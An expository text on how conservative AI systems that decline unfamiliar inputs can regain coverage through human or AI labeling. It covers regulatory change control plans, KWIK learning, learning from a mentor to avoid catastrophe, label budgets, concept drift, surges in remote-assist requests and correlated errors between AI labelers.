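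Suppose software flags possible strokes on brain scans of adults. Its manufacturer might get authorization for a plan to retrain it on images from new scanner models. Each new version would have to match the original's accuracy on a fixed test set and pass a test on 300 labeled scans from the new machine. If it passed, hospitals could use it without the manufacturer applying again. The manufacturer would still need a new application to cover children, even if the software had gradually come to accept scans of older teenagers. The plan sets this limit in advance, so a series of small updates can't move it.

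A plan shortens the wait for approval, but someone still has to label the 300 scans. The plan also works only for changes that the manufacturer can foresee, such as new scanner models. Changes in how doctors order scans once they use other AI tools are much less predictable, and each one might require a new application.

Regulators in other countries are considering similar rules. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has issued guidance meant to harmonize such plans for software.

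Generative AI makes planning harder because many products depend on a model that another company trains and updates. A manufacturer can describe its own future changes in a plan, but it may not know what its supplier will change or when. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the agency is asking how manufacturers should modify such devices over time, and that formal guidance is still to come. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

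## Asking people to label what the system declines

Retraining, online updating and change control plans all need correct answers for new kinds of input, and often only people can supply them. A conservative system could learn from people's answers to the inputs it declines and gradually need less help. Whether this works depends on how many labels the system needs and on its *label budget*, the number of inputs that people can label in a given period.

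### Being right or saying "I don't know"

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced KWIK learning in 2008. For each input, a KWIK learner must either give an answer within a set margin $\varepsilon$ of the truth or output "I don't know", in which case it observes the outcome. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all of its answers must be within the margin. A problem is KWIK-learnable if some algorithm can keep the total number of "I don't know"s below a limit that may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the size of the problem, but not on how long the algorithm runs.

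If there are finitely many candidate rules and no errors in the labels, the learner only has to ask when the remaining rules disagree. Each reply eliminates at least one rule, so with $N$ rules the learner asks at most $N-1$ questions, or three for the four rules in the number game. This limit holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary chooses, so self-induced changes in the inputs can't raise it. El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee, by contrast, requires all inputs to come from one distribution.

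The learner may still have to ask many questions. Suppose a bank approves loans up to some limit, which could be any of the 101 whole thousands from $0 to $100,000. If applicants ask for $100,000, then $99,000, and so on down, and the bank declines them all, each reply eliminates only one limit and the learner has to ask 100 questions. A learner that was allowed to make mistakes would give the answer that most of the remaining limits imply. Each mistake would then eliminate at least half of those limits, so it would make at most six mistakes.

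The system also has to ask more questions when outcomes are random. Under a standard bound, estimating the repayment rate of one kind of borrower to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 185 loans, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 740.

KWIK learning works however the inputs change, as long as the correct answer for each input stays the same. Once the learner has eliminated every possible limit except $40,000, it never requests another label. If the bank then lowers its limit to $30,000, the learner will keep approving loans of $35,000.

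### A mentor who can prevent catastrophe

Most learning theory lets a system make many mistakes as long as they become rare. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers irreparable mistakes, such as a fatal medical error. The system receives a sequence of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$. For each one, it either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a *mentor*, who shows it what to do. The mentor follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$, which assigns an action to every input and doesn't have to be perfect.

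The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, provided that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is therefore the product of the payoffs. A system with a payoff of 0.999 at every step looks safe, but over 1,000 steps its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 37%. The system's *regret* is the difference between the mentor's chance and its own:

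$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The system never observes payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions. To make use of them on new inputs, it needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

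If two inputs are similar, the mentor's action for one is almost as safe for the other. With $L=1$, copying the mentor's action from an input 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point of risk.

The goal is for both the regret and the share of inputs that require a question to approach zero as $T$ grows. Such a system would eventually be almost as safe as its mentor while rarely asking for help.

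### When a few questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this without further assumptions. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of inputs, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

In the proof, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into many equal sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky action, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help the system identify them in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million inputs, and the system asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in those and is wrong about half the time. With $L=1$, each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000 of causing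 a catastrophe. But the system takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The difficulty in this case is that the mentor's policy is too irregular to infer from a few examples. The input distribution and the payoffs never change, and the result holds even if the system knows every input in advance.

### When the questions become rare

The positive result assumes that the system knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that the class is simple enough to learn. One version requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary could force on the best possible learner. The other requires a finite VC dimension and inputs that are not too concentrated. Only the second version can apply when the loan limit could be any amount, because that class has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite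 Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can always choose a loan between the largest one known to be acceptable and the smallest one known to be too large.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers that weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It picks a policy at random according to these weights and usually follows it. It asks the mentor on a small random share of inputs and whenever the mentor has not shown the proposed action on any sufficiently similar input. Learning the weights limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how much risk each mistake adds.

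Regret and the rate of questions both approach zero, but the guaranteed pace can be extremely slow. With $n$ features per input, and ignoring logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the bound on the rate of questions like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The table shows the factor by which the number of inputs must grow to halve each bound.

| Features per input | To halve the bound on regret | To halve the bound on the share of questions |
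|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 5 | 2,048 times | 4.2 million times |
| 10 | 2.1 million times | 4.4 trillion times |

A real system might learn much faster than these worst-case limits, but the theorem gives an operator little reason to expect questions to become rare within a few years if each input has many features.

### What AI may change without breaking the guarantee

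The theorem allows each input to depend on everything that happened earlier, including the system's own actions, so it covers a great deal of self-induced shift. For example, the guarantee still holds if applicants rewrite their applications after seeing which ones the system accepted.

Regret compares the system with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it leaves out any harm from having caused those inputs. Suppose a delivery company's system sends many trucks over a mountain pass and then decides whether each truck should continue in the snow. A human dispatcher would have sent fewer trucks. The regret measures how well the system handles the trucks that reach the pass, but not the danger of having sent so many. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, describes a later result for environments that actions can change permanently. The result compares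 the system's expected reward with the mentor's and shows that the average gap per step approaches zero, as does the rate at which the system asks questions.

The version based on VC dimension also limits how concentrated the inputs can be. For some number $\sigma$, no region may receive more than $1/\sigma$ times its share under a uniform distribution. Suppose AI agents start to write half of all requests, and their requests are so alike that they fill only 0.01% of the space of possible ones. Then $\sigma$ can be at most 0.0002, and the bound on regret, which is proportional to $1/\sigma$, becomes very weak. In practice, near-identical requests might be easy to handle, because one answer could settle them all. But they are a problem if they cluster around the boundary between two actions, as when borrowers learn the bank's limit and ask for amounts just above and below it.

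When AI changes the correct answers, it breaks the condition that the mentor's policy is fixed. Suppose a fraud reviewer once taught a shop's filter to block automated purchases but would now accept many of them, because they come from customers' AI agents. A new purchase may look just like an old one, so the filter has no special reason to ask about it. Random questions would eventually reveal the change, but the algorithm weights old and new replies equally, so it might take a long time to adjust.

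If the reviewer hasn't noticed the change either, the mentor's policy is still fixed and the theorem may still apply. It then guarantees only that the filter will do nearly as well as an out-of-date reviewer.

An operator could discard old answers and ask again, but then the questions would never become rare. If a system handles 2,000 kinds of case and each answer stays reliable for 90 days, people have to answer about 22 questions a day for as long as the system runs.

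### Knowing when to ask

The theorem for permanently changing environments also requires the system to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Even a good measure can fail if a small difference sharply changes the risk. In one of Plaut's examples, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a system that compared spots only by size would wrongly treat the two as alike.

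Plaut describes a test of real novelty detectors in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the system collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the system hand control to an expert for the rest of the level.

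Two sophisticated kinds of novelty detector did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Plaut suggests that they failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those they usually have to detect. Two simple methods did best. One asked when the system's confidence in its next move was low, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step. With the second method, a request becomes more likely the longer a level takes, and a long level often means that the system has missed the coin. This method works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in this game.

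### How many labels people can provide

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, cite an estimated labeling capacity of 80 samples a day for malware detection, which they credit to Miller (2015), *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*. Miller treats expert reviewers as a limited resource and tests how much different numbers of reviews improve a detector, using samples spanning 2.5 years. With 80 reviews a day, the detector caught 89% of malware, compared with 72% without reviewers. Since 80 is a limit set in an experiment, it indicates a plausible scale of effort but doesn't measure how much labeling companies actually do.

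By that standard, the Transcendent malware detector declined few enough apps for people to label. Barbero and colleagues set its thresholds so that it would decline about 20 apps a day, and over four years it declined an average of 26. The number rose each year, but 80 reviews a day is about three times the average. The reviews would also have been worthwhile, because for two of the three versions tested, the underlying classifier would have missed all of the malware that Transcendent declined.

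The comparison depends on how many apps arrive. At Transcendent's calibration limit of 15%, an app store receiving 10,000 apps a day could decline 1,500. If AI tools help people write more apps, the number of declined apps can rise even if the share stays the same.

The effect of a label also depends on how many inputs it makes familiar. Suppose a company can label 80 inputs a day, or 7,200 in a 90-day quarter. If the quarter's unfamiliar inputs fall into 50 kinds, it can label 144 examples of each. If they fall into 5,000 kinds, it can label only one or two examples of each, which may be too few for the system to learn from and are certainly too few to test whether it has learned. Labeling therefore helps more with inputs from a new standard interface, which fall into a few common kinds, than with inputs from inventive attackers, which fall into many rare ones.

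### Labels that go out of date

In *selective sampling*, a system predicts an answer for each input and then decides whether to ask for the correct one. Moroshko and Crammer (2014), in *Selective Sampling with Drift*, study this problem when the correct answers change. Their method calculates a score whose size, $m$, reflects how confident the system is, and asks with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+m},$$

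where $a$ controls how often it asks overall. With $a=1$, it always asks when the score is 0, half the time when $m$ is 1 and a tenth of the time when $m$ is 9. Even a confident system therefore keeps asking some questions.

They tested the method on 10,000 artificial examples and 9,298 images of handwritten digits, changing the rule that determined the correct answers after every 500 examples. For the digits, they changed which ones counted as positive, so a 7 might be positive in one period and negative in the next, even though the images themselves were no more unusual than before.

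Earlier research had found that in a stable world, a system could get close to the accuracy it would have with every label by using only a small fraction of them. Moroshko and Crammer found that a system needs many more labels under drift, because labels that follow an old rule don't help it learn a new one. Their method came fairly close to full accuracy with about half the labels. With only a tenth, every method they tested performed poorly after the rule changed.

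One competing method, BBQ, can stop requesting labels too early. It requests a label only when an input falls where it has gathered little evidence, and each label adds evidence. BBQ was the best method until the first change. By then, it had almost stopped requesting labels, so it received few of the ones that would have corrected it, and its accuracy dropped sharply. A method that updated only after mistakes took longer to settle but handled the change better.

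Changing the rule every 500 examples is an extreme form of concept shift, and a real system could need a much smaller fraction of the labels. But BBQ's failure doesn't depend on how fast the rule changes, because any system that stops asking for labels once it is confident can miss a later change in the correct answers.

### Why flagged inputs can be poor examples

An operator with a fixed label budget also has to decide which inputs to label, and the declined ones seem the obvious choice. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach on systems that identify devices, such as smart speakers and cameras, from their network traffic. Firmware updates and other software changes alter that traffic over time.

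They trained a classifier on data from late 2021 and used it on 3.4 million traffic records from 21 types of device in 2022 and 2023. Its F1 was 0.974 at first but declined from mid-2022. Retraining each week on all new traffic almost completely prevented the decline, but required labeling about 33,000 records a week. The reviewers in Miller's experiment could have labeled 560 a week, or 1.7% of that number.

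Azizi and colleagues then limited labeling to 0.1% of traffic, about 33 records a week, and compared ways of allocating the labels. For some methods, they varied the number of labels from week to week within that limit.

| Records chosen for labeling | Share labeled | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the full budget | 0.100% | 0.8970 |
| Lowest confidence | 0.100% | 0.8845 |
| Lowest confidence within each predicted device type | 0.123% | 0.8905 |
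| Random, with more labels when a drift detector flags more records | 0.083% | 0.8934 |
| Random, with more labels when more records have low confidence | 0.087% | 0.8942 |
| Random, with the number of labels varied arbitrarily | 0.050% | 0.8797 |

At the same cost, randomly chosen records were better training examples than those the classifier was least sure of. The difference was only 1.25 points, about three times the standard deviation between repeated runs with random sampling. The drift detector was more useful for deciding when to label more records than for choosing which ones to label.

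They also tried labeling every record that the drift detector flagged, which gave an average F1 of 0.917. Choosing records at random, at the detector's current flagging rate, gave 0.965. But random selection labeled 10.15% of traffic, compared with 2.66% when labeling only flagged records, so part of its advantage came from having nearly four times as many labels.

The flagged records made poor training examples because they covered only some of the new traffic patterns. In the week starting July 30, 2022, the classifier's F1 for the Google Nest Mini fell from 0.938 to 0.446. After the classifier was retrained on the flagged records, its F1 fell further the following week, to 0.389. The detector learned from the same labels as the classifier, so it flagged fewer records over time and never learned the patterns it had missed at first.

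Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs a week, of which 300 belong to a new kind that its detector flags and 100 to a new kind that it misses. If people label 40 flagged inputs, all 40 are of the first kind. A random sample of 40 inputs would include about 12 of the first kind and four of the second, and the chance of missing the second kind is only about 1.5%. But random sampling is poor at finding rare cases. A sample of 40 has a 96% chance of missing a kind that makes up one input in a thousand, whereas a detector that could detect this kind would flag it every time.

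Low confidence can be a poor guide for other reasons. The least certain inputs may be nearly identical, so the second label adds little to the first. They may also be ambiguous, which more labels can't fix. Herzog and colleagues' malware detectors made most of their errors outside the 400 lowest-confidence apps each month, so labeling those apps couldn't directly correct most errors. But Miller developed other strategies for choosing samples to review, which improved detection by 17 percentage points over choosing the least certain ones.

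A conservative system needs labels for the inputs it declines and for a random sample of the inputs it accepts. If people handle the declined inputs anyway, their answers can serve as labels with little extra work, and the system needs those labels to regain coverage. Labeling the accepted sample is additional work that doesn't immediately increase coverage, so a busy operator may skip it. But then nobody checks for the confident mistakes that the safeguard is supposed to prevent.

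Azizi and colleagues used one kind of classifier on traffic from one laboratory, and they didn't let it abstain. Their results give reason not to rely on flagged inputs alone, but they don't establish the best mix of flagged and other inputs for a conservative system.

### Many questions at once

A daily budget relies on questions arriving at a manageable pace. On December 20, 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo later said that its driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars stopped in the road while they waited for replies, which added to the congestion.

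A backlog can build quickly. Suppose ten workers can together answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. For one hour, requests arrive at 30 a minute. By the end of that hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take half an hour to reach a worker. Yet over the whole day, the workers receive only 30% of the requests they could have answered. The theorem on asking for help doesn't rule out such a backlog, because it bounds the total number of questions but not how many arrive together.

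The power cut shows a risk of using many copies of one system. An input unfamiliar to one copy is probably unfamiliar to all of them, so their requests for human help arrive at the same time. AI didn't cause this shift, so the case isn't evidence that AI makes inputs unfamiliar. But a self-induced shift could cause a similar surge, for example when a popular AI agent is updated and its messages to thousands of companies change overnight.

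One fix can also serve every copy of a system. Waymo said it would give its whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. A change like this can replace thousands of separate replies from people, but a mistake in it would affect every car.

Plaut accepts that asking for help may become unworkable if there are too many AI systems per supervisor. Plaut responds that nobody should use AI for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, although commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. The agenda also proposes that systems act cautiously until help arrives, perhaps by doing nothing. But a car that does nothing in the middle of an intersection blocks everyone else.

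### Acting without a mentor

If nobody can answer, a system could explore on its own in small steps. Plaut describes a 2026 result with Sarah Liaw in which a system chooses between acting and a safe fallback that gives zero reward. The system has information about how far each situation is from its training data, but not about how well its skills will transfer. It starts by acting in situations close to that data and keeps abstaining in very distant ones. As the planned period of use gets longer, the region it can explore grows, and its average loss compared with the best possible policy approaches zero.

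This would restore coverage without a label budget, but the system has to observe the reward from its own actions, so the method doesn't help a bank that must wait two years for a loan's outcome. The proof also assumes that rewards change gradually with distance and that situations come independently from one fixed distribution, which rules out continuing self-induced shift.

Quitting tasks may reduce helpfulness only slightly where risky situations are uncommon. In another project, Plaut and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers. Instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment didn't separate the effect of quitting from that of reminding the models about safety. The scores also came from a language model, so the result depends on how well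 one AI system can judge another.

### AI labelers

AI models could label far more inputs than people can, so the label budget would be much less of a constraint. But an AI labeler may be wrong about the same inputs as the system that learns from its labels. Plaut raises this objection to using one AI system to supervise another, since the supervisor may also generalize badly to new situations.

The extreme case is a system that labels its own inputs. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a malware detector that combines five models and updates them using its own predictions as labels. On their data, this kept its performance stable for most of two years. In the last four months, the predicted labels became poor, and performance deteriorated as the models learned from them. DroidEvolver is designed to exclude unreliable predictions, but in every test period it rejected more correct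 predictions than it kept.

A separate labeler helps only if its errors differ from the system's. Suppose a system and an AI labeler answer yes-or-no questions about unfamiliar inputs, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The operator adds an input to the reference set when the two agree.

| | Independent errors | 80% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 88% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 8% |
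| Inputs on which they agree | 82% | 96% |
| Wrong labels among those | 1.2% | 8.3% |

When the two models share errors, they agree more often, but the labels they agree on are wrong about seven times as often. An operator who took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the worse labeler. Models trained on similar web text may well share many errors, and if both were trained before the correct answers changed, they may agree on the old ones.

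Giving an AI labeler information that the first system lacked can make it more independent of that system than using a different model would. A labeler that runs a program and records whether it crashes has evidence that the system that wrote the program didn't have. A labeler that sees only the photograph the first system declined has no extra evidence, though it may be a better model.

People can also use their limited reviewing time to check the AI labeler. Suppose it labels 10,000 inputs and reviewers examine 400 at random. If they find 20 errors, the labeler's true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. At 80 reviews a day, this takes five days, compared with 125 days to label all 10,000 by hand. The estimate applies only to the set of inputs they sampled from, so the reviewers have to repeat the check as the inputs change. They also need to know the correct answers, which is hardest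 for the newest kinds of input.
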